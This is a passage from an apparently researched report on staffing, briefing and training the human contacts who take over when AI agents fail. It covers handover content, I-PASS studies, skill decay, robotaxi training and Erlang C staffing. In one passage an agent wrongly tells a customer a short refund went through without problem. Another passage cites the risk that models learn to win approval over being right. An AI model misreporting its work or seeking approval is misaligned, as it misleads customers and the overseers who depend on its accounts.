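Earlier handovers also send the contact more cases, and a contact who receives too many harmless ones starts to skim. The Alibaba data don't show how early a handover should happen, because the company did not vary the timing at random. The retailer could test this by handing over a random half of its disputed cases after one objection and the other half after two, then comparing how often customers get in touch again and how much time the contact spends.

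### What the agent should send

Wang and colleagues reproduce a chat in which a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent first asked about a closed transaction, then apologised and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker took over, asked the customer to confirm the order number, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. The customer thanked the worker warmly, but the agent's software already worked with the order data and could have passed on the order number and both amounts.

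A handover should contain whatever the contact would otherwise have to ask for or work out again. For most cases this comes to six things: the request, the facts already checked, the actions already taken, the reason for the escalation, the decision that is still open, and the deadline. Suppose the retailer's agent hands over a dispute about two chairs at 3:10 p.m. on 3 December:

| Part | Handover for order 72260 |
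|---|---|
| Request | Customer's message: "I sent both chairs back and you only paid me for one." |
| Facts checked | Order system: two chairs at €90 each. Warehouse: one chair scanned on 2 December. Not checked: the carrier's record of the parcel. |
| Actions taken | €90 paid on 2 December. Two emails to the customer stating that one chair arrived. No payment waiting. |
| Reason for escalation | The customer disputed the same answer twice. |
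| Open decision | Pay another €90, or ask the warehouse to search for the second chair first? |
| Deadline | 6 p.m. for today's payments. |

The contact opens the carrier's record and sees that the parcel weighed 15 kg. One packed chair weighs 7.5 kg, so the customer very probably returned both. The contact pays the other €90 and asks the warehouse how it missed a chair. Without the line about what the agent had not checked, the contact might have reread the warehouse record and sent the customer the same answer a third time.

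Each part prevents a different mistake. A contact who doesn't know what actions the agent has taken may pay twice, and one who isn't told which decision is open may spend ten minutes on a case that only needs a yes or no. A contact who knows the reason for the escalation can tell whether to find a missing fact, get a missing permission or calm someone down.

Software should copy the facts, actions and amounts from the log and the outside systems. The agent can describe the decision still to be made, but its description may be too narrow. If the agent had asked only whether to refuse the claim a third time, the contact should still have considered paying. The customer should also hear that a person has taken over and has read the conversation, so they don't have to start again.

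### Evidence from structured handovers in hospitals

The Alibaba experiment did not vary what workers received at the takeover, so it can't show whether a fixed handover format helps. Hospitals have tested such formats for years, because doctors hand over all their patients at the end of a shift. The best-known format is I-PASS, an acronym for five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the incoming doctor repeats the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

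*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the largest early test, in nine hospitals with 10,740 patient admissions. After doctors started using I-PASS, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, or by 23%. Preventable harmful errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3, or by 30%. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which suggests that the hospitals had not simply become less thorough in recording problems. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before. But because every hospital adopted the programme, another change during the same period could explain part of the improvement. Errors also fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

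In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) extended the programme to 32 hospitals. The share of written handovers that usually or always included all five parts rose from 10% to 74%. Doctors in training reported 47% fewer cases of harm from a bad handover. But they knew their hospital had introduced the programme, and there was again no control group. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that teaches I-PASS, although statisticians unconnected to the company analysed the data.

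A randomised trial in Argentina found no such benefit. Six intensive care units for children adopted I-PASS at staggered times, so researchers could compare units that had started with units that had not. A Chinese summary, *BMJ子刊:在阿根廷的儿科重症监护病房中改善交接和减少不良事件的计划的实施* (2021), reports the results. Doctors included more of the required information in their handovers, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without the programme. The 95% interval runs from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so a small benefit is possible, but one as large as the 30% in the 2014 study is unlikely for these units. Staff did not think that communication had improved either.

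Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in surgery when they examined 705 electronic handovers for *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. Eight of nine items were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications such as urinary tract infections had not changed significantly. These events are fairly rare and have many causes, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

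A fixed format therefore makes handovers more complete, and this improvement can last. It is uncertain whether the format also reduces errors, because the clear reductions come from studies without a control group. Training may partly explain the different results. All the I-PASS programmes combined the format with other measures, and *When teamwork is not enough*, a study of teamwork in hospitals, notes that such formats generally need training, coaching and continued monitoring to become routine.

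Software can remove one of these difficulties by blocking any handover that has an empty field. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* describes a children's ward where software filled in part of a structured handover from the patient's record. Nurses spent less time on handovers and made fewer mistakes in them, but the study compared two separate periods and was not randomised. Even when a form is complete, the contact may not read it, and its contents may be wrong.

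The retailer should adopt two parts of I-PASS that the list of six lacks. One is a contingency plan, such as "if the bank rejects the payment, ask the customer for new account details". The other is having the receiver repeat the case back. The customer is a better choice than the agent to confirm this summary, since the agent may have misunderstood the case. A contact who writes "You returned two chairs and we paid for one, is that right?" can catch a misunderstanding before any money moves.

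### A proposed standard for escalation messages

Companies that use agents from several suppliers would benefit from a common format. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that develops technical standards for the internet, and has no official approval. Its only author is from the company MyAuberge. The version of 5 September 2026 expires in March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

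In the proposal, control software outside the agent decides when to escalate. It escalates when a policy requires a person, when the agent reports that it is unsure, or in eight other situations, such as a conflict between two countries' laws or an exhausted budget. The software then blocks the agent from changing anything in the case until a person decides, though the agent can still read data. This would prevent the refund agent from making another payment while the contact is reading.

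The escalation message has required fields for the case, the session and the agent's permissions, and for the following:

- the type of trigger and its details;
- the current state of the case, and the actions the agent could take if the person approves;
- the people to contact, in order, and how long each has to answer;
- a summary of the agent's past trustworthiness;
- the time of creation and a digital signature that reveals tampering.

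If the agent declared its intentions, the message also includes its goal, its confidence and the action it wants to take. The person can approve, approve with conditions, choose a different action, end the session or ask for more time. If the problem is a shortage of resources, they can also approve more. Approval does not override the company's policies, so a clerk could not use it to exceed a payment limit. Anyone who ends a session must give a written reason, which could deter a hesitant contact from doing so.

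Compared with the six parts above, Sato's format covers the reason for escalation and the open decision well. Its main weakness for a contact who corrects errors is the lack of a general field for actions already taken or facts already checked. Only escalations about suspected serious harm or lawbreaking must include a summary of the evidence. The time limits set how soon a person must answer, but apart from legal reporting deadlines, the format has no field for when a remedy stops working. The agent also describes its goal in its own words instead of the customer's. These gaps make sense for a system that mainly asks permission before acting, and a retailer could put the missing items in an optional field that Sato leaves open.

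Sato also wants the software to detect tired approvers. In one example, a person has approved 40 requests and is now deciding in less than three seconds instead of 45, so the software blocks further approvals for 30 minutes. The check is sensible, since someone who decides in three seconds can't have read much, but the draft offers no experimental evidence for its thresholds. A deputy would also have to cover the break, because if the retailer has only one contact, blocking that person for half an hour could let an overpayment leave with the 6 p.m. batch.

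### Specialised supervisors or mixed roles

A company also has to decide whether to employ specialists who only supervise agents and take over when they fail, or to give this work to people who also handle ordinary cases. The Alibaba experiment provides no direct comparison, because all its supervisors did both kinds of work.

The study does show a benefit of mixed roles. Supervisors' ratings on the chats they handled themselves rose by 0.091 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attention, because supervisors switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent six seconds less per chat on other things. They had as many chats open as before, but the agent was doing part of the work in some of them.

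The small gain per chat applied to 94.2% of the chats, and the loss of 0.412 points to the other 5.8%. The weighted average is a gain of about 0.06, close to the measured overall change of 0.055, which was not statistically significant. If the effects per chat stayed the same, the average would turn negative once the agent took on more than about 18% of the chats. The effects would probably change, since a worker with more agents to watch has less attention to spare, but a company whose agent handles most of its customers should not expect the gains to offset the losses as they did at Alibaba.

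Specialists might notice a deteriorating chat sooner because they have no ordinary customers to attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest that using specialists would help most where customers often become frustrated, but they did not test this. However, specialists would spend their days with people an agent has already annoyed. In the Tuck School of Business article, Lu asks, "Who wants that?" and recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for these workers. Specialists may also gradually become less familiar with the ordinary work they are supposed to correct.

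The retailer's forty escalations a week, at six minutes each, take four hours, which is far too little work for a full-time specialist. An experienced clerk who also handles ordinary cases is the obvious choice, but Alibaba's results suggest that the clerk may finish an ordinary case before turning to an escalated one. The retailer can reduce this risk by naming one clerk as the contact for each shift and letting escalations interrupt that clerk's other work. A colleague then has to take over the interrupted cases, or the clerk will have a good reason to put off the escalation.

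## Training contacts and keeping their knowledge current

The clerk who takes over from the retailer's agent has probably decided thousands of refund claims by hand, and at first that experience is enough. Over time, though, the clerk forgets the details of individual cases, the agent changes until the clerk's understanding of it is wrong, and the clerk gets worse at work they no longer do.

### Three kinds of loss

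An annual training day would come too late for the first two of these losses and would probably be too little for the last.

| What the contact loses | How fast | Warning signs | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a case | Hours to weeks | Repeats a check; asks the customer for something already on record | A short note whenever the case pauses |
| Knowledge of the agent | At once, with each update | Predicts the agent's behaviour wrongly; blames new errors on old causes | A briefing before the update goes live |
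| Skill in the underlying work | Months to years | Makes more mistakes on cases handled without the agent; accepts decisions they can't explain | Regular work without the agent |

Training does little to help a contact remember a case. Suppose the warehouse finds the missing chair from order 72260 on 9 December, six days after the contact paid the customer the second €90. After handling several other disputes, the contact may read "second chair found" as a reason to pay again. A note prevents this: "Paid €90 on 3 December because of the parcel's weight. Nothing more is due if the chair turns up." The note also helps a colleague who picks up the case on another shift.

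A contact's knowledge of the agent can suddenly become wrong. Once the engineer has given every refund its own number, a lost reply can no longer cause a double payment, but a contact who remembers the coffee grinder will still look for one when the next double payment appears and will miss the new cause. The typical problem can also change. In one of the letters that Interiano and other company representatives sent to Senator Markey, Motional reported that about 90% of its remote assistance sessions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 that share was about 6%, because the cars had become better at avoiding obstacles themselves. An assistant who trained in 2022 and learned nothing afterwards would have prepared mainly for a problem that now accounts for a small share of sessions.

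Loss of working skill is the hardest to notice because the agent's good results hide it. If the contact agrees with the agent's refusals and the agent is usually right, nobody finds out whether the contact could have reached the same decisions alone.

### Bainbridge's argument and its application to AI agents

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator needs practice to take over well, but the automation has removed that practice. Operators therefore have less skill when they take over, even though takeovers usually happen in unusual conditions that require more.

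Bainbridge applied this to thinking as well as to manual control. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Someone who has only attended lectures will not understand or remember much. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state, and manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Earlier training doesn't replace that time, so a contact needs a few minutes with the record even when they know the work thoroughly.

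Most people who supervised automated plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. A company that buys an agent to save labour may therefore still need to invest heavily in training.

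*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, applies the argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations or doubt a conclusion, and those who delegate it from the start may never learn to do the task. The three researchers add a risk that did not exist in Bainbridge's plants. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models may become better at getting approval than at being right.

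They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow over many steps, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. A simpler answer for escalation contacts is that people adapt through practice, and a contact who sees a serious error twice a year gets almost none.

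The argument is plausible, but an organisation cannot use it to estimate how much skill its contacts will lose or how soon. Much of the position paper's evidence comes from self-reports and from people who used other kinds of AI, such as chatbots for writing essays. Better measurements exist for skills that people stopped using, for doctors who worked with AI, and for people who learned with it.

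### How fast unused skills fade

In 1998 Arthur and colleagues combined 189 measurements from 53 articles on what happens to skills without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that they found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. The second figure is shaky because only 2% of the measurements, about four, came from gaps that long, while half came from gaps of a week or less.

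*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), by Tatel and Ackerman, is based on 1,344 measurements from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. After six months, a person who had average accuracy just after training would be more accurate than only about 32% of newly trained people. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. If the same holds for refund decisions, an out-of-practice contact will start making mistakes well before they slow down, and may not notice.

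But the meta-analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as typing or inserting a breathing tube, so 6.5 months is not a timetable for refund clerks. Clerks could forget faster, because older reviews Tatel cites found that people retain physical skills better than factual knowledge. They could also forget more slowly, because accuracy lasted longer on real tasks than on artificial laboratory ones. Nearly half of the gaps Tatel analyzed were a week or shorter.

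Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had occasional practice or tests during the gap, and that people relearned a skill faster than they had first learned it. In a 1906 experiment, a psychologist practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then needed less time to recover his speed than he had needed to reach it. A contact who returns from a year's leave therefore needs a refresher, but probably not the whole course.

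### Doctors who used AI during colonoscopies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Two European studies tested whether doctors who had used such software became worse at finding polyps without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises and criticises the Polish study, by Budzyń and colleagues. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the Norwegian study.

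| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | Experienced: 1,075 before, 1,045 after. Less experienced: 678 before, 476 after |
| Timing of the "after" examinations | While the doctors used AI in other examinations | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| Success means finding | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
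| Success rate without AI | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

The Polish decline was statistically significant (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), but neither Norwegian change was. The Polish doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience, so the result is worrying if the software caused it. However, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long they spent looking.

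The patients differed too. Men, who have more adenomas, made up 38% of the patients before and 45% after, which should have raised the detection rate slightly rather than lowered it. After adjusting for sex, age and other factors, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. But the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

Among the six experienced doctors in Norway, the 95% interval for the odds runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. A moderate lasting loss is therefore possible, but one as large as Poland's is unlikely, as far as two different measures can be compared. Three of the six doctors found fewer polyps afterwards and three found more.

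Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may last only while doctors keep using the software. That would reconcile the two studies, but it would not reassure an organisation with an escalation contact. The retailer's agent keeps running, so its contact is like the Polish doctors, who relied on AI but had to work without it from time to time.

The evidence that AI makes clinicians worse is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review from October, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation. It also describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. General lessons about the limits of AI are therefore a poor substitute for practice in the work itself.

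### Learning with an AI assistant

A contact who joins after the agent is deployed must build skills from scratch while AI is available. To test how well this works, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior software developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew, and let a random half use an AI assistant. They did the study at Anthropic, which sells such assistants. One reason they gave for it was that people will still need the skill to catch errors as coding becomes automated.

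On a quiz straight afterwards, developers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though several reports call it "17% lower". Engineer's Codex, a programming blog, gives a fairly large effect size of 0.74 and says the gap was widest on debugging questions. This matters because contacts have to find faults in someone else's work. The assistant did not clearly save time either, with medians of about 19.5 minutes with it and 23 without.

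InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. However, the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the weaker ones may have delegated more.

Evidence from a call centre points the other way. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers while a software company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the worker decided whether to send them. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New workers gained the most, and those with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

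When the assistant broke down and workers had to manage without it, those who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, which the company had based partly on what its best workers wrote. However, outages were rare, and finishing chats faster does not always mean handling them more correctly.

### Why the findings differ

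The call-centre workers kept doing the whole job. They read the complaint, considered a suggestion, sent a reply and saw how the customer reacted, so they got the practice and feedback that Bainbridge considered necessary. The developers who delegated their code got a working result without having to find out why it worked. The colonoscopy doctors were in between. They still moved the camera and removed the polyps, but the software did some of the searching.

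Experience also matters. A new worker can learn a lot from suggestions based on the best colleagues' work, while an expert has little to learn from them and has existing skill to lose. This would fit the small drop in quality among experienced call-centre workers and the decline among Polish doctors. It would also fit *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which reports that doctors trained with AI support later performed better on their own, although the study included only six doctors. Experience does not explain Shen and Tamkin's result, since their developers were new to the library and still learned less.

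The studies also use measures that are not equivalent: a quiz straight after a task, a detection rate over several months of examinations, and the length of a chat during an outage. No study has followed escalation contacts over several years, the period organisations would most like to know about.

The contact for an autonomous agent gets the least practice of all these people, because the agent does the whole task and the contact sees only the failures. Bainbridge's argument should therefore apply more strongly to contacts than to call-centre workers with an assistant. A retailer should assume that its contacts will lose skill unless they keep practising, and should test them to check this.

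### Remedies compared

Regular unaided work is the most direct remedy for loss of skill. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi likewise want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. For the retailer, this means having a clerk decide some ordinary refund requests without the agent's help. The clerk should record a decision before seeing what the agent would have done. Comparing the two decisions gives the clerk feedback and occasionally exposes a mistake by the agent.

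The assistance has to be switched off during these hours. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more when it was cheaper to ask, and those who had asked for it did worse once it was gone. Part of the difference may be that weaker puzzle solvers were more likely to ask. Even so, a help button one click away would defeat the purpose of these hours.

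Rotation provides the same practice in larger blocks. A clerk might spend one week as the contact and three weeks on ordinary cases, much as the Alibaba workers combined both kinds of work. Rotation also gives clerks a rest from angry customers. Once the agent handles all the ordinary cases, rotation works only if the retailer reserves some for clerks.

Unaided work offers hardly any practice with rare errors, so contacts need simulations too. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator was enough to teach how a process behaves, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. The retailer can therefore build simulations cheaply from stored logs and the test copy of its systems. A contact might open the grinder case as it looked at 11:20, with the amounts changed and the explanation removed, and have to find and correct the error before 6 p.m. on a simulated clock.

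Simulations can only cover errors that someone has anticipated, so Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. For refund errors, one such strategy is to work out what the customer should have received, compare it with the payment system's record, look for other runs on the same order, and stop the agent if the error is spreading. The trainer should vary the errors so that contacts practise this strategy instead of memorising the double-payment case.

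Briefings update only contacts' knowledge of the agent, but nothing else updates it in time. The engineer can prepare one by running the same 200 stored cases through the old and new versions in the test copy and listing the cases where their decisions differ. Half an hour is enough to go through five of those cases and answer three questions: what can the agent do now that it couldn't before, which familiar errors should no longer occur, and which of the contact's remedies have changed? Contacts also need a briefing when the provider updates the model, even if the retailer has changed nothing.

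Requalification requires contacts to pass a test at regular intervals to keep the post. The test restores little skill beyond the practice it provides, but it identifies people who need help and gives everyone a reason to attend the rest of the training. It can also frighten people into hiding their weaknesses, particularly if they lose pay for a poor result.

### Training and requalification in robotaxi companies

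Robotaxi companies have to train remote assistants to help vehicles that usually manage alone. Motional's programme takes about 60 days and moves from the classroom to a closed course, then to real work with an instructor watching. May Mobility's trainees begin with a bootcamp of several days and interactive simulations. They must pass knowledge and simulation tests before supporting real vehicles, first on private roads and then, under supervision, in public traffic.

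Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request, and the software gives them only the tools they are certified to use. The same approach would suit the retailer. A new clerk could qualify first for wrong amounts, then for wrongly refused claims, and finally for misdirected emails, where a mistake can break data protection law. Every clerk could still stop the agent from their first day.

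The companies respond differently to mistakes. Waymo immediately withdraws an assistant's certificate and requires remedial training before they return. Tesla takes an assistant off duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility turns the mishandled event into a training simulation and counsels the assistant individually, but dismisses people whose problems are severe or persist. The simulation is the best idea to copy, since it lets every colleague learn from one person's error. Withdrawing certificates immediately protects passengers, but it may discourage people from admitting mistakes that nobody else noticed.

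All Waymo assistants retrain for recertification every six months, and Zoox provides additional training when its tools or service areas change. A refund contact needs both regular retraining, because skills fade, and extra training when the work suddenly changes. Waymo's six-month interval does not transfer directly, though. Robotaxi assistants answer requests throughout their shift, and many presumably also practise by driving to work, since most of these companies require a driving licence. Refund contacts have no similar practice outside work. The letters also contain no test results from before and after retraining, so they do not show that it works.

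### Rules for nuclear plant operators

Nuclear plants have a longer record of preparing people for rare failures. In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood what was happening in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to have a shift technical advisor, someone with an engineering education who helps the operators diagnose abnormal events but does not run the controls. The retailer can similarly pair the clerk, who knows refunds, with an engineer on duty who knows the agent. Both still need simulations, because neither sees many serious failures.

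Under the Commission's rules as of 2025, licensed operators went through a requalification programme in cycles of at most two years, with a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. They also had to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep their licence active. Anyone who fell short had to complete 40 hours under supervision before working alone again.

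The rule on recent work is the most useful one for an escalation contact, because a clerk can pass a test in January and not see a difficult case until June, when the result is weak evidence of the clerk's current skill. The retailer could require a minimum number of hours of unaided work each quarter, and a supervised day for anyone who falls short or returns from a long absence.

### Monthly practice for a team of 14

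Suppose the retailer trains 14 clerks to take turns as the contact. They share 40 escalations a week, so each of them handles fewer than three, which comes to about 17 minutes of practice. That is plainly too little to maintain anyone's skill. The following programme would add seven hours a month for each clerk:

| Activity | Hours per clerk | Hours for 14 clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund requests without the agent | 4 | 56 |
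| One session of simulated errors, with discussion | 1 | 14 |
| Two briefings on updates, 30 minutes each | 1 | 14 |
| Requalification, six hours every half-year | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 7 | 98 |

If a full-time clerk has 140 working hours a month after holidays and breaks, the programme takes up 5% of each clerk's time, or 0.7 of a full-time post for the team. The engineer and the trainer also need time to prepare. If the agent changes every week instead of every fortnight, the briefings take another 14 hours, which raises the total to 112 hours a month.

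More than half of the 98 hours produce useful work. At six minutes a request, the clerks decide 560 refund requests a month, about one in 155 of those the retailer receives. A random selection would consist mostly of easy requests, so the retailer should take half of the 560 from the types that customers often dispute. Customers whose requests go to the clerks will wait longer than if the agent had decided, which is a real drawback but affects few people.

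No study establishes that four hours of unaided work are enough. The nuclear rule of seven eight-hour shifts a quarter comes to almost 19 hours a month, or 261 for a team of 14, but refund errors are much less dangerous than errors at a nuclear plant. The retailer can begin with four hours and increase them if clerks start to miss seeded errors, the known mistakes it places among their cases. It should protect the hours in the rota, because a busy manager will cancel practice first and the consequences take months to appear.

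### Where experienced contacts will come from

All this assumes the retailer already has experienced clerks. Companies have usually found them among people who spent a year or two on simple cases, which are the first cases agents take over. Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of operators therefore applies to recruitment as well as training.

A shortage of experienced contacts may not appear at first, because any experienced clerks who lose their jobs to agents will be available to hire. It would come later, when those people retire or lose their skills and few others have replaced them. The shortage could come as a surprise because, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), companies and researchers have far more data on how people use existing skills than on whether anyone is acquiring new ones. The paper argues that current data would be poor at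 detecting a large-scale erosion of learning by AI, not that such erosion is already happening.

Suppose four of the retailer's 14 contacts leave each year, a clerk needs 18 months of ordinary work before becoming a contact, and half of the beginners drop out or prove unsuitable at the end. To replace the contacts who leave, the retailer has to take on eight beginners a year and will employ 12 at any time. At ten requests an hour, they would decide about 16,800 requests a month, nearly a fifth of the total. Reserving that much work for people would cost far more than the 98 hours of practice.

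A good assistant might shorten the preparation. If beginners needed only six months, four at a time would be enough, and they would handle about 6% of the requests. This is conceivable because workers with the assistant in the call-centre study reached in two months a level that otherwise took more than six. But that study measured how quickly workers resolved ordinary problems, and the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned least about finding faults. Beginners should therefore use an assistant that explains the returns policy and comments on their decisions, and they should decide some cases without it from the start.

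Several smaller companies could share a training programme, or pay a call centre to train clerks for them. Hiring experienced people from elsewhere is cheaper for any one company, but it doesn't train anyone to replace them, so it fails once every company relies on it.

Recruiters will also find experience harder to judge. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. It notes that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one used it to learn and the other used it to avoid learning. Its results are consistent with the idea that contests without AI select those who have learned. The data are observational, but the retailer can still use a similar test in hiring. Before appointing a contact, it can give each candidate ten old refund disputes and the returns policy, without an AI assistant, and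 see which errors they find.

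## Working out how many contacts are needed

Even a well-trained contact can't correct an error while busy with another case. This is rarely a problem for the retailer, whose 40 escalations a week take four hours in total. A contact who is on duty for 60 hours a week is busy for 6.7% of that time and can take about 93% of cases immediately. The retailer needs one contact on duty, a deputy for absences, and a plan for the day when a faulty discount code affects 600 orders.

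Larger companies have to calculate how many contacts they need. Suppose the retailer grows into a marketplace whose agent carries out 10,000 runs an hour. The agent escalates 0.4% of them, or 40 an hour, and each case takes a contact 15 minutes because the easy ones no longer reach a person.

### Offered load and the Erlang C formula

The offered load is the number of cases per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes, here 40 × 0.25 = 10, so ten contacts are busy on average. With only ten on duty, the queue would keep growing, because cases arrive irregularly and time lost to idleness in quiet periods can't be recovered in busy ones.

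Call centres usually find the right number with the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges. It assumes that cases arrive at random around a known average rate, that all contacts work equally fast and take cases in order of arrival, and that nobody in the queue gives up. It also assumes that many cases are short and a few are very long (an exponential distribution). For an offered load R, N contacts and an average handling time S, the calculation has three steps:

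1. Add up 1 + R + R²/2! + R³/3! and so on, for N terms in all. Call the total A. The sign ! means multiplying all whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 1 × 2 × 3.
2. Calculate B = Rᴺ/N! × N/(N − R). The chance that a new case has to wait is B/(A + B).
3. Multiply that chance by S/(N − R) to get the average wait.

A represents the cases where at least one contact is free, and B represents the cases where all are busy. With a load of 10 and twelve contacts, A is 15,348 and B is 12,526. The chance of waiting is 12,526/27,874 = 0.449, and the average wait is 0.449 × 15/2 = 3.4 minutes.

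| Contacts on duty | Share of time busy | Cases that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 10 min 14 s |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 3 min 22 s |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 1 min 26 s |
| 14 | 71% | 17% | 39 s |
| 16 | 63% | 6% | 9 s |

These averages include the cases that don't wait at all. With twelve contacts, the 45% of cases that do wait take 7.5 minutes on average to reach someone. Adding a thirteenth and fourteenth contact cuts the average wait by four-fifths, but another two save only half a minute. Fourteen is a reasonable choice for the marketplace, although they will be idle more than a quarter of the time, which a manager may see as waste.

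### Longer cases and wrong forecasts

A small increase in handling time can use up most of the spare capacity. If a badly arranged record adds five minutes of reading to each case, the load rises to 40 × 20/60 = 13.3. Fourteen contacts can still keep up in the long run, but the chance of waiting rises to 0.803, and the average wait to 0.803 × 20/0.667 = 24 minutes. About 41% of cases would wait longer than 20 minutes, so an overpayment escalated at 5:30 p.m. would often miss the 6 p.m. batch. Bringing the average wait back to about 40 seconds would take 18 contacts, so a page that saves five minutes of reading per case avoids the need for four more people on every shift.

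Forecasts of the number of cases are often wrong too. Robbins's *Evaluating the Performance of the Erlang Models for Call Centers* cites a comparison of four months of forecasts with actual calls in 11 call-centre projects. The average error was more than 10% in eight of the projects and more than 25% in four. If the marketplace receives 50 cases an hour when it expected 40, the average wait with fourteen contacts rises from 39 seconds to almost six minutes.

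Robbins considers Erlang C's most doubtful assumption for call centres to be that nobody hangs up. Callers do hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone else, so Erlang C tends to predict longer waits than callers really have. A variant called Erlang A allows for callers who hang up, but in Robbins's simulations it often predicted waits that were too short. Erlang C suits an escalation contact better than it suits an ordinary call centre, because a monitoring program does not hang up, and when a customer does, the wrong refund still needs correcting. With agents, the assumption that calls arrive at random causes the trouble instead.

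### One hour with three times as many cases

Suppose something goes wrong and 120 cases arrive in one hour instead of 40. Fourteen contacts finish four cases each, or 56 in total, which leaves a backlog of 64. The last case to arrive in that hour waits 64/56 of an hour, or about 69 minutes. Arrivals then return to 40 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by 16 an hour and takes four more hours to clear. These figures are approximate because they assume that cases arrive and are finished at a steady rate.

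If each case took 20 minutes, the same hour would create a much worse backlog. The contacts would finish only 42 cases and leave 78 waiting. After that hour, they could finish two more cases an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog would take 39 hours.

Erlang C doesn't account for surges in which cases share a cause. It allows for several unrelated cases happening to arrive close together, but chance alone would practically never bring 120 cases in an hour that normally brings 40.

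### Why agents' errors arrive together

Fourteen clerks who decide refunds by hand make different mistakes at different times. An agent applies the same model and instructions in every run, so a flaw in either affects every similar request from the moment it appears. A flaw can appear when the provider releases an update that changes how the model reads receipts, or when a colleague changes one sentence in the returns policy. A monitoring program raises an alarm for each affected run, so the contacts receive hundreds of cases from one mistake.

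Agents also depend on the same outside systems. If the payment system stops responding for ten minutes, every run that needs it then can end like the coffee grinder refund. Even when all the software works, an outside event such as a postal strike can make thousands of returns late in the same week, and the agent may refuse them all.

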